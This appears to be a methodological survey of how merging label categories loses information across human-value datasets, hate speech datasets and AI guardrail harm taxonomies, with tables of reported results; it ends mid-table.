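Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life, such as security or achievement. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience two such conflicts between the four higher-order groups of values. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, which here means preserving order and custom. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, conflicts with self-transcendence, which is concern for others.

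| Four groups | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independence of thought; independence of action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Openness to change or self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources; face (public image) |
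| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Conformity | Obeying rules; not upsetting others |
| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation or self-transcendence | No agreed counterpart | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern for all people; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, tested the longer list on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that their answers distinguished the 19 values. Schwartz and colleagues invite researchers to use as many categories as suit their purpose, whether 19, ten, four or two. Anyone with the fine labels can produce a coarser level by combining neighbouring values.

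### What disappears at each step

Moving from 19 values to ten merges personal security (one's own safety) with societal security (stability and order in society). Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that measured the two separately. In all three countries, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security didn't predict it at all. With a single security score, researchers would have wrongly concluded that people concerned about their own safety are wary of immigration.

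The same step merges independence of thought with independence of action. Earlier studies had found that people who value self-direction score high on the personality trait Openness. When Schwartz and colleagues reanalysed one dataset with the two separated, only independence of thought accounted for the link.

Merging the ten values into four groups removes larger differences. Benevolence is concern for people one knows, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. A woman who cancels a family holiday to give the money to a charity abroad has put universalism ahead of benevolence. The four-group version classes both values as self-transcendence, so her choice no longer looks like a conflict between values.

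The entropy formula from the first section measures each loss. In the test portion of ValuesML, a collection of news articles and political manifestos labelled with the 19 values, each label carries about 3.9 bits on average. Merging the 19 values into ten removes 0.9 bits, and merging the ten into four removes another 1.1, so about half the information is lost. This calculation treats each label as a separate item, puts face under power and hedonism under self-enhancement, and leaves out humility, which is very rare.

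### Values on a boundary

Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between stimulation and achievement on the circle. Like stimulation, it involves seeking enjoyable experiences, and like achievement, it serves the self. *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 21,374 short scenarios, puts hedonism under self-enhancement. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) counts it under both self-enhancement and openness to change.

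A text about pleasure is taken to oppose concern for others if hedonism is grouped under self-enhancement, and conservation if it is grouped under openness. The grouping also changes the counts. In Yeste and Rosso's test data, hedonism appears in about 11% of the sentences labelled "openness" and 5% of those labelled "self-enhancement". Someone who pooled four-group labels from two projects with different rules for hedonism could not find and move these sentences.

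Face and humility are similarly hard to place among the ten values. Face lies between power and security, because prestige gives people influence over others and protects them from attacks on their reputation. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) converted an earlier classifier's predictions to the ten values and assigned face and humility to none of them. Another team could reasonably have counted face as power, since the 2012 paper lists it as a component of power.

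### Merging to ten values in order to pool

van der Meer and colleagues also merged labels to train their own classifier. They wanted to combine ValueNet, which has ten values, with a set of arguments labelled with 20 values adapted from the refined theory. Nobody could split ValueNet's labels without rereading the scenarios, so they mapped the 20 values back to ten. The table shows F1 scores for BERT.

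| Training data | Tested on ValueNet | Tested on arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Arguments | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Pooling the datasets produced one model that worked fairly well on both kinds of text. It improved results on arguments by 0.05 and lowered them on ValueNet by 0.03. As with the fairness classifiers, the test labels were merged too, so these results don't show what the merge removed.

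A second merge affected only ValueNet, whose annotators had recorded whether each scenario would promote a value, harm it or be unrelated to it. Van der Meer and colleagues combined "promote" and "harm" into one positive class because they needed to know only whether a value was relevant. A scenario about locking the door and one about leaving it open could therefore both become positive examples of security.

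They then used the classifier to estimate the values of about 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Security was the most frequent value among users who discussed Brexit, but the label doesn't distinguish users writing about national order from those writing about their own safety, a distinction that mattered for attitudes to immigration. Most of the team's 100 statistical tests favoured the conclusion that users who disagreed had value profiles at least as similar as those of users who agreed. Coarse categories may have hidden some differences, but so could errors in estimating values from comments.

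### Do the broader groups help a classifier?

If the higher-order groups reflect how values are related, a classifier might do better by identifying the group before choosing the specific value within it. Yeste and Rosso tested this on all 74,231 sentences of ValuesML, using the benchmark's machine translations into English. They trained on 44,758 sentences, tuned on 14,904 and tested on 14,569. About half the sentences express no value, and humility appears in only 0.21% of the test sentences. The original labels distinguish between attaining a value and constraining it, but Yeste and Rosso merged these labels, so a sentence about restored order and one about rioting can both be labelled "societal security".

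They derived eight broad categories from the 19 values. Four are the usual higher-order groups. The other four come from dividing the circle in half in two different ways: growth and self-protection, and personal focus and social focus. A sentence belongs to a category if it expresses at least one of that category's values. The categories overlap. For instance, achievement counts as both growth and self-protection, and face counts as both self-enhancement and conservation.

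The main model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT small enough to train on a modest graphics card. Yeste and Rosso compared three arrangements:

- A direct classifier predicts the 19 values from the sentence.
- A gated classifier first predicts the broad category and rejects every fine value in that category if the category seems absent.
- A cascade adds an earlier gate that asks whether the sentence expresses any value at all.

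A gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a value that the direct classifier missed. The share of true cases that the gated system finds (its recall) is

recall with gate = recall without gate × share of those correct finds that the gate lets through

If the direct classifier finds 60% of the sentences about tradition and the conservation gate lets 80% of those through, recall falls to 48%. Each additional gate can lower it further.

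The broad categories were easier to detect than the fine values, but by different amounts. Average F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection, 0.57 for personal and social focus, 0.51 for self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and 0.42 for openness and conservation. Openness is probably hard to detect because it appears in only 8% of sentences.

The gate for "any value" changed no score by more than 0.01 on the full test set. On the tuning data, scores for the broad categories rose by 0.14 to 0.20 when Yeste and Rosso counted only sentences that had passed the gate. These scores rose because the gate had removed many sentences without values, which made the task easier.

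Gating the fine values didn't help either. The table gives the average F1 for the fine values within each category. The last column gives the scores from averaging the predictions of several DeBERTa models.

| Category | Gated | Direct | Several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.271 | 0.286 | 0.303 |
| Self-protection | 0.306 | 0.321 | 0.342 |
| Social focus | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.345 |
| Personal focus | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.317 |
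| Openness to change | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| Conservation | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.313 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.307 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.337 |

The direct classifier scored higher in seven of the eight categories, and its lead was statistically significant in four. Combining several models significantly improved scores in three.

Calibrating the decision thresholds helped more reliably than using the hierarchy. A classifier usually accepts a value when it assigns that value a probability of 0.5 or above. Rare values seldom reach that level, so Yeste and Rosso set a separate threshold for each value, chosen to find as many true cases as possible while keeping at least 40% of positive predictions correct. For the fine-grained values, this performed significantly better than the fixed threshold in every category with a reported test.

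The evidence for calibration is weaker on the broad categories. Yeste and Rosso credit it with raising the score for personal and social focus from 0.41 to 0.57, but calibrating the plain model raised its score only to 0.43. The models that reached 0.57 also received extra features, such as the names of people and places or counts of words associated with worry. For openness and conservation, calibrating the plain model lowered its score from 0.42 to 0.38.

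Yeste and Rosso ran each model once and advise caution about differences of one or two points, and most of the gap between gated and direct classifiers falls within that range. They tested only hard gates, so using the category's probability as a hint might still help. The language models they tried had under 10 billion parameters and did worse than DeBERTa, which is weak evidence about much larger ones. The experiment kept all 19 labels for training, so it didn't test merging them.

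Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter in *Whose Values?*, where 1,079 people rated values in social media posts. Raters began with the broad groups and saw the finer values only in groups they had marked as present. This saves time, but a rater who sees no conservation in a post is never asked whether it expresses societal security.

Some evidence suggests that explaining fine distinctions helps models more than filtering by group. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short passages that define the values and contrast neighbouring ones, such as personal and societal security. Adding the two most relevant passages to the input improved every type of model they tested. Random passages also helped DeBERTa, but large language models improved only with relevant ones.

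### Sorting free-form values into ten dimensions

Some researchers start with values described in ordinary language and have a language model sort them into Schwartz's categories. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, did this in SOLAR, a system that uses a Reddit user's earlier comments to predict whether that user will find someone's behaviour acceptable. The data cover 18,669 judgments by eight very active users of r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

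In one version, GPT-4o lists the values in a comment and then maps each to the "most relevant" of Schwartz's ten. Another version keeps open-ended descriptions of which value outweighed which, grouped into 111 clusters. SOLAR uses either kind of record to choose five past examples, which GPT-4o reads before predicting the new judgment. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A situation counts as controversial if less than 70% of the forum agreed on it.

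| Basis for choosing examples | All situations | Controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| Comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| Open-ended value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Lee and Goldwasser suggest that ten values are too abstract to represent people's views of everyday situations. That is plausible, but the open-ended version also records which value a person preferred, so its lead can't be due to finer categories alone. The ten-value version scored only about a point lower than the version with plain comments. For the two users with the most one-sided judgments, all three versions scored about 73 across all situations.

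*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset that starts with much finer labels. Participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered questions about realistic situations and ranked the values behind their answers. They chose from short lists drawn from 396 plainly worded values, such as "respecting people's privacy and boundaries", and could add their own. For one analysis, GPT-5.4 assigned each chosen value to exactly one of Schwartz's ten dimensions, with instructions to "choose the closest one" if several seemed related.

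This rule keeps only the dimension the model picks, with no record of how close the others came. One of the 396 values, "balancing personal autonomy with group harmony", combines self-direction with something close to conformity, which is opposite self-direction on Schwartz's circle. Assigning the value to any single dimension loses that balance. The rule also has no option for "none of these", so a value such as "basing decisions on solid evidence" must be assigned to a dimension even if it fits none of them well, and nobody can later count how many values fitted badly.

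Yao and colleagues lose more information when they score the dimensions. A participant's top value gets a strength of 2 and every other chosen value gets 1. If several values map to the same dimension, only the highest strength counts. Suppose someone ranks social harmony first, then freedom of choice, then privacy, and the model maps harmony to security and the other two to self-direction. Security scores 2 and self-direction scores 1, as if the person had never mentioned privacy. Adding the strengths would have produced a tie. Keeping the maximum treats two separate reasons as one, though adding would give a dimension extra weight when people list near-synonyms.

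Conflicts between values in the same dimension disappear. For example, a novelist deciding whether to use a friend's secrets weighs creativity against privacy. Yao and colleagues name both as considerations that self-direction can cover, and they warn that merging them can hide why people reach different judgments. If the novelist chose only those two values and both were assigned to self-direction, the analysis would drop the record, because it requires at least two dimensions per record.

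These choices affect one of the study's main findings. Yao and colleagues tested whether a participant's answers to a standard Schwartz questionnaire predict how that person ranks values in concrete situations. The questionnaire ordered pairs of dimensions correctly about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that abstract profiles are a weak guide to real decisions. But under their scoring, every dimension except the top one has a strength of 1, so the test checks only whether the questionnaire places the top dimension above the others. Mapping errors would also push the result towards 50%. The 53% figure therefore probably understates how well the questionnaire predicts rankings, though the conclusion may well be right. The dataset keeps the original values and their ranks, so other researchers can repeat the test with a different mapping.

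### How far the theory justifies merging

The case for merging is stronger for Schwartz's values than for fairness, because his coarser categories combine neighbouring values with related motives, whereas people's scores for equality and proportionality were only weakly related. Merging neighbours also keeps opposite values apart, so a four-group label still distinguishes ambition from concern for others. Four groups may be enough for a study of broad political outlooks.

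But Schwartz and colleagues leave the number of categories to researchers who know what they want to study. Someone who releases a pooled dataset doesn't know what later users will study. Ten values might be fine for comparing the tone of two newspapers but misleading for a study of immigration.

The circle also has no natural boundaries between values. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of the space was "arbitrary", and Qiu and colleagues repeat the point while using ten values "for simplicity". Any division separates some close neighbours and groups some values that are far apart. In Yeste and Rosso's mapping, conservation extends from face to humility, so a politician protecting a reputation and a monk avoiding praise can receive the same label. Researchers can sometimes use the circle without dividing it. One of the measures van der Meer and colleagues used to compare users' value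 profiles treated neighbouring values as partly similar.

The levels also don't fit neatly inside one another. Personal security belongs to the personal half of the circle and societal security to the social half. An analyst with 19 labels can therefore divide texts by personal and social focus, but an analyst with ten can't, because "security" covers both. The theory gives researchers a good reason to merge neighbouring values when a question calls for it, but no reason to delete the 19 labels, because only those labels let them build all the other groupings.

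## Hate speech and toxicity datasets that share a label but not a definition

Hate speech datasets are harder to combine safely than datasets labeled with Schwartz's values. People who merge Schwartz's values can see which labels they are combining, but many hate speech datasets already use the same labels, so their categories seem to match. One team's "hate" may include attacks on men, for example, while another team's excludes them. Hate speech researchers were the first to study such mismatches closely, but they also affect the hate and discrimination categories in guardrail datasets, which developers use to train filters for AI models.

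### Four words for harmful language

Researchers use "hateful", "offensive", "abusive" and "toxic" for overlapping sets of texts, but the criterion for each word is different. Under most definitions, a hateful text attacks people because of a group they belong to. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) points out that some definitions of "abusive" depend on the writer's intention to harm, which readers can't always tell from the text. Whether a text is offensive depends on who reads it. Perspective, a moderation tool from Jigsaw and Google, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

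Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, give the example of someone calling a named politician the dumbest in the US. Many readers would find this offensive, and it fits Perspective's definition of toxic. It is abusive if the writer meant to hurt the politician. But it isn't hateful, because it doesn't attack the politician as a member of a group.

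*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) defines toxic speech as text with vulgar or profane language. Under that definition, a complaint about a vegetable is toxic if it contains swearing, even though it is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion.

### Comparing six datasets by their words

Fortuna and colleagues compared six public datasets in English. They first gave equivalent categories the same name, using the published definitions.

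| Dataset | Texts | Original categories | Standardised categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 16,914 tweets | Sexism; racism | Misogyny-sexism; racism; both together as hate speech |
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech; offensive | The same, and both together as toxicity |
| AMI | 4,000 tweets | Misogyny, with five subtypes | Misogyny-sexism |
| HatEval | 9,000 tweets | Hate speech; aggression | Hate speech; aggressive hate speech |
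| TRAC | 12,000 Facebook texts | Overt aggression; covert aggression | The same, and both together as aggression |
| Toxkaggle | 159,571 Wikipedia comments | Toxic; severe toxic; obscene; threat; insult; identity hate | Identity hate became hate speech; the rest kept their names |

They then used FastText, a program that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Averaging these lists over a message gives its position, and averaging over all the messages in a category gives the category's centre. They measured how far apart two centres a and b were by cosine distance:

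distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

Several categories with the same standardised name differed in content. Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's hate speech and Toxkaggle's identity hate, but Waseem's hate speech was not among the five categories nearest to Davidson's. HatEval's hate speech was closer to TRAC's covert aggression than to Davidson's hate speech. Waseem's sexism was closer to Toxkaggle's general "toxic" category than to AMI's misogyny, which Fortuna and colleagues had treated as equivalent to Waseem's sexism. Toxkaggle's toxic comments and TRAC's aggressive posts were far apart, although "toxicity" and "aggression" are both umbrella terms for harmful language.

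Some categories with different names were similar. The closest category to Davidson's "offensive" among the other datasets was AMI's misogyny. Waseem's racism was close to both kinds of TRAC aggression, and Toxkaggle's insults and obscenities were hard to tell apart.

These distances show that the texts differ, but not why. Averaged word vectors mostly reflect vocabulary and subject, so a sentence that expresses hatred of women and one that condemns it can have similar vectors. The teams also searched for texts differently. Davidson's team, for instance, began with a list of hate-related terms, while HatEval's team looked for hostility towards immigrants and women. Two teams with identical definitions could therefore have produced distant categories.

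In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues tested how well Perspective's toxicity score separated each category from harmless messages. Its F1 for general toxicity was higher on Davidson than on Toxkaggle, and its F1 for TRAC's aggression was lower still. Part of this pattern arises because harmful messages are more common in some datasets than in others. About 83% of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.91. On Toxkaggle, where about 10% of comments are harmful, it would score only 0.18. But prevalence can't explain the poor result on TRAC, where flagging everything would score 0.73. The TRAC result is better evidence that TRAC's "aggression" should not be merged with "toxicity".

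The study is now dated, since its word vectors ignore context and its version of Perspective predates current language models. But definitions still differ. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets, old and new, and found that 17% gave no definition, 53% adopted an earlier one and 30% wrote their own. Fortuna and colleagues had urged researchers to reuse existing categories wherever possible. Wang and colleagues argue instead that no single definition can cover hate speech, and that researchers should choose one that suits their purpose and document the values behind it. If they are right, the definitions in pooled datasets will continue to differ even when every team has worked carefully.

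### Which parts of the definition vary

Melis and colleagues identified 14 elements in 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platforms, official bodies and chatbots. Nearly all the definitions include a target and some kind of hostile content. By their coding, 16 list attributes such as race or religion, but only seven explicitly require the attack to be about such an attribute. Only one mentions that hate can be implicit. Of the definitions that Wang and colleagues found, 36% refer to an intention, such as inciting violence.

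*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) gives the definitions behind four widely used datasets. HateXplain uses Davidson's categories, so its row uses Davidson's definition.

| Dataset | Who can be a target | Quoting or rejecting hate |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Marginalised groups, but not men, white people or heterosexuals as such | Not hate |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Anyone attacked for an innate characteristic | Not stated |
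| HateXplain | Any social group | Depends on context |
| HateCheck | Protected groups and their members | Not hate |

Melis and colleagues tested whether such differences affect classification by having three language models label the same texts using different definitions. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences.

| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best of the other definitions |
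|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

HateCheck's own definition helped only Flan-T5. Single sentences in a definition also changed which mistakes a model made. When the definition mentioned that hate can be implicit, Mistral missed 16% of the implicit hate and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless sentences that resemble hate. When the definition instead excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions, Mistral missed 27% and wrongly flagged 23%. Two teams could each use one of these definitions, call their results "hate speech" and produce systematically different labels.

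These models are small and old, but current ones are sensitive to definitions too. Paschalides and colleagues tested models including GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, and found that supplying a dataset's definition changed up to 28% of a model's predictions. Supplying the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 29% of comparisons and reduced it in just as many. With the definitions supplied, GPT-6 Sol had an F1 of 0.98 on HateCheck but only 0.68 on Measuring Hate Speech. The real comments in Measuring Hate Speech are harder to judge than HateCheck's sentences, which were written to test particular points. Some of the gap may also be because annotators did not follow the written definition.

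### Three ways to treat "offensive"

Pooling projects usually reduce every dataset to two labels, hate and not hate, so they must decide how to treat posts labelled "offensive". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) counts them as hate. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, counts them as not hate. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) leaves out HateXplain's offensive posts. The table shows how each rule would change the share of posts labelled "hate" in HateXplain's test set and in all of Davidson.

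| Treatment of "offensive" | HateXplain | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as hate | 59% | 83% |
| Counted as not hate | 31% | 6% |
| Left out | 43% | 26% |

Counting offensive tweets as hate in the Davidson dataset produces a merged class that is 93% offensive tweets and 7% hate. By the entropy formula, the merge loses only 0.37 bits per item, but a classifier trained on the result learns "hate" mainly from tweets that most annotators judged offensive rather than hateful.

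*Self-Train, Then Buy* counts a Davidson tweet with an "offensive" majority as hate if at least one annotator chose hate, and leaves out the other offensive tweets. Tweets with an "offensive" majority make up 69.8% of its hate examples. Pooling this version with one that follows the majority would combine two meanings of "hate" from the same annotations.

### What researchers gain from pooling

Researchers have good reason to pool hate speech data, since classifiers trained on one dataset often do badly on others. Paschalides and colleagues found that F1 scores dropped by up to 54 points. Dang and colleagues compared BERT models trained on datasets in one language with a model trained on all 16 of their datasets.

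| Test language | Training texts in that language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72,791 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| German | 27,948 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Spanish | 17,675 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

Pooling helped in the two languages with less data and made no difference in English, which fits the statistical argument that merging is most useful for small samples. Dang and colleagues warn that putting hate, offence and abuse in one class oversimplifies them and may inflate some results. The test labels are also merged, as they were for the fairness classifiers.

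Edman and colleagues showed that pooling datasets can help without merging their labels. They combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples, and turned each dataset's categories into questions for a language model with 4 billion parameters. The jointly trained model beat models trained on individual datasets in 14 of 17 tasks, with an average score of 70.3 compared with 68.0. Some of the largest gains were on fine-grained categories. Joint training helped the model distinguish "discredit" from "dominance" in a misogyny dataset, apparently because another dataset makes a similar distinction between "derogation" and "animosity". Merging these four categories into "hate" would have removed the examples that taught the model the difference.

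Most of the benefit still came from training on the dataset used for testing. The base model averaged 50.4 without any training on the pool, 56.4 after training on every dataset except the one being tested, and 70.3 when that dataset was included. A model trained on a dataset learns its subjects and style as well as its definitions, so definitions can't account for all of the last increase.

In HatEval, the label "targeted" means that a tweet is aimed at an individual, while other datasets also count groups. On a pair of HatEval tasks, one of which uses this label, the base model scored 33.3. Training on the other datasets lowered the score to 29.3, and adding HatEval's own data raised it to 80.0. The difference in definitions may have contributed to this jump, but part of it is probably because the other task in the pair has no close equivalent in the other datasets.

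Edman and colleagues kept the original labels but not the definitions, which were unavailable for many of the datasets. The question "Should the text be classified as hateful?" might therefore accompany examples from several datasets, although the correct answer depends on which dataset's definition applies. The definition is then hidden context, meaning that it influenced the human judgment but is missing from the model's input.

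### Stated and unstated distinctions

Davidson's annotators used separate labels for "hate speech" and "offensive". Merging the labels removes this distinction from the pooled file, but anyone can see what was merged and recover the distinction from the original data.

Two datasets can both use the label "hate" but disagree about who can be a target. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) uses the example "white men are trash". HateXplain counts white people and men as possible targets of hate, while Dynamic excludes them, so the first would label this sentence "hate" and the second "not hate". Because the two "hate" labels have the same name, combining them doesn't look like merging categories, but it hides the disagreement over targets, which has no label of its own.

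Suppose a combined dataset contains 300 similar sentences from datasets that count them as hate and 100 from datasets that don't. A classifier that sees only the text minimises its training loss by giving each sentence a 75% chance of being hate. Each source dataset has a definite rule, so the 75% reflects only how many examples each contributed. A developer might mistake it for uncertainty about the sentence.

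Keeping the name of the source dataset helps if its definition covers the disputed case. Of the six definitions that Khurana and colleagues examined, two include dominant groups such as men and white people as possible targets, two exclude them and two don't mention them. Where the definition doesn't mention them, individual annotators decided. The labels may not match even a clear rule. Measuring Hate Speech includes men as possible targets, yet one comment calling men trash was labelled "hate" and two others were not.

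This may be why Khurana and colleagues found that classifiers did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions, though differences in the texts could also be responsible. Either way, a published definition is not enough to show that two labels match. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), researchers tried to evaluate a detector with ready-made pooled collections but could not use the labels. Many French texts labelled as hate were merely aggressive under the researchers' definition, and many English tweets labelled as harmless were clearly derogatory towards a group, so people had to judge the texts again.

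## Harm categories merged across red-team and guardrail datasets

Besides hate speech, AI developers try to detect harms such as fraud, self-harm, privacy violations and help with making weapons. Datasets for these harms also use different category lists, so developers who combine them often merge categories. A filter trained on the combined dataset can report only the categories that remain after merging.

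### What guardrails do and why their builders pool data

A guardrail is a classifier that labels users' messages to an AI model, the model's replies, or both as safe or unsafe, and usually assigns the unsafe ones to a category. Developers use guardrails to block messages in live products and to grade other models in safety tests. The right response to an unsafe message often depends on its category. A company may want to show a helpline number to someone who writes about suicide, but refuse someone who wants help with fraud.

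Many red-team datasets contain only harmful requests, so a guardrail trained on them alone would have no examples of what to let through. Moderation datasets include ordinary conversations, which provide those examples. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that researchers had built many of them in parallel, with very different goals.

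As a result, the datasets cover harms unevenly. A common reference point is the list of twelve hazards in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), published for MLCommons, a non-profit group that develops AI benchmarks. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) checked six Arabic datasets against eleven of these hazards. The broadest dataset covered nine, and none covered child sexual exploitation.

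### How GuardZoo got from nine datasets to 15 categories

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations, about half of them unsafe. The sources range from 632 to 9,219 items and include user chats, red-team prompts and records of AI agents using software. Some had detailed harm categories, while others had only safe or unsafe labels.

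The team reduced the categories in two steps. It first combined those that seemed to mean the same thing, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another, which left 19 categories. It then merged categories that often occurred together, which left 15. For example, hate speech and discrimination became part of "Hate Speech, Discrimination, & Harassment".

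A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain that merge. The table gives the number of unsafe conversations that have only the category shown.

| GuardZoo category | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, discrimination and harassment | 2,259 |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 1,929 |
| Physical harm, weapons and drugs | 1,758 |
| Animal abuse | 259 |
| Mental health crisis | 132 |
| Child abuse | 70 |

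Mo and colleagues kept child abuse separate with 70 such conversations, yet they merged three harms into what became the largest category of all.

### Why co-occurrence is a weak reason to merge

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot for a job advert that will put off older applicants without mentioning age. The chatbot suggests asking for "recent graduates" and "digital natives". The advert insults nobody and may sound lawful, but its purpose is to exclude applicants because of their age. Conversely, someone can shout abuse at an ethnic group without denying anyone a job, a home or a service.

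The two harms can still appear together most of the time. Imagine 1,000 conversations in the merged category, of which 700 contain both hate speech and discrimination, 250 only hate speech and 50 only discrimination. Then 93% of the conversations with discrimination also contain hate speech. A filter that detects only hate speech would catch 950 of the 1,000, a recall of 95%, but its developer could not tell from the merged labels that it had missed all 50 cases like the job advert.

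Mo and colleagues don't report how often the two harms co-occur in their data, and they don't compare guardrails trained with and without the merge. They didn't need to merge the categories to handle overlap, because GuardZoo lets a conversation have several labels, and about 35% of its unsafe conversations have more than one. Someone labelling a racist rant that also calls for a hiring ban could have chosen both "hate speech" and "discrimination".

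How often harms co-occur also depends on who labels them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 datasets, three of which are also in GuardZoo. In the larger part of this corpus, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts received two categories. GuardZoo's conversations may well contain more harms each, because they include replies and agents' actions, but Llama Guard 3 also tends to name a single category.

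The merge fits poorly with Mo and colleagues' main argument that different harms need different decision boundaries and that one model struggles to learn them all. They therefore trained five small specialised guardrails and a router that sends each conversation to the relevant ones. On data from the same sources, their best system's average F1 across the categories was less than 0.005 higher than the best single guardrail's, and both rounded to 0.71. Every system used the merged categories, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of merging.

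### Why the GuardZoo team relabelled everything

The easiest way to apply new categories is to convert the old labels by rule. Mo and colleagues rejected this because it "introduces mismatch and noise". *SalamahBench* maps several datasets to the MLCommons hazards, and its conversion tables illustrate the problem.

| Original category | Source | New category |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | WildGuardMix | Violent crimes |
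| Physical harm | X-Safety | Others (harm) |
| Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation | WildGuardMix | Others (harm) |
| Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation | Arabic safeguard dataset | Specialized advice |
| Insult | RTP-LX | Hate |
| Harassment and bullying | HarmBench | Others (harm) |
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | WildGuardMix | Hate |

Two similar texts can therefore start with different labels because they came from different datasets. The rule for insults also conflicts with the MLCommons definition of hate, which covers attacks on characteristics such as race or religion but not on someone's profession. Ten of X-Safety's 14 categories became "Others", partly because several describe a style of prompt rather than a harm. Abdelnasser and colleagues had AI judges and then people check the prompts and categories, so the finished benchmark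 may contain few of these errors, but a team that used only the conversion rules would keep them all.

The GuardZoo team relabelled its whole corpus in two phases. Three language models from different companies, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, each judged whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of the 15 categories applied. The team accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both points, which happened for 20,133 conversations (62%). Human annotators labelled the other 12,327 using written definitions and examples from the original datasets.

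Relabelling removes the clash of definitions found in pooled hate speech data, but it doesn't restore discrimination as a separate harm, because neither the models nor the annotators had a label for it. Models that agree on a broad category may disagree on a narrower one, and each disagreement meant more work for the annotators, so keeping the 19 categories would have added to their work. But they were already reading more than 12,000 conversations with definitions to refer to, so this was a good opportunity to record discrimination separately.

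GuardZoo also shows how poorly guardrail categories transfer. Before any training on GuardZoo, Llama Guard 3 8B distinguished safe from unsafe conversations with 70% accuracy, but its average F1 on the 15 categories was only 0.04. Training raised these figures to 88% and 0.69. On two sources excluded from training, the average F1 fell to 0.29. GuardZoo applies the same definitions to every source, so differences in definition can't explain that drop. More likely causes are differences in the texts and in how often each harm occurs.

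### Six sets of definitions applied to the same conversations

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of definitions affects labels. They took 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely reused red-team dataset, and had the same model, GPT-5.4, label them under six sets of definitions. Four were published sets from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and NVIDIA's AEGIS safety taxonomy. The other two came from Berlin and Swanda's team at Cisco. One defined each category in a paragraph, and the other was a detailed rulebook with more than 300 lines on harassment alone.

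The table shows how often two sets of labels disagreed, from the closest pair to the furthest apart. Harassment fell between these two categories.

| Category | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations | Approximate number out of 392 |
|---|---|---|
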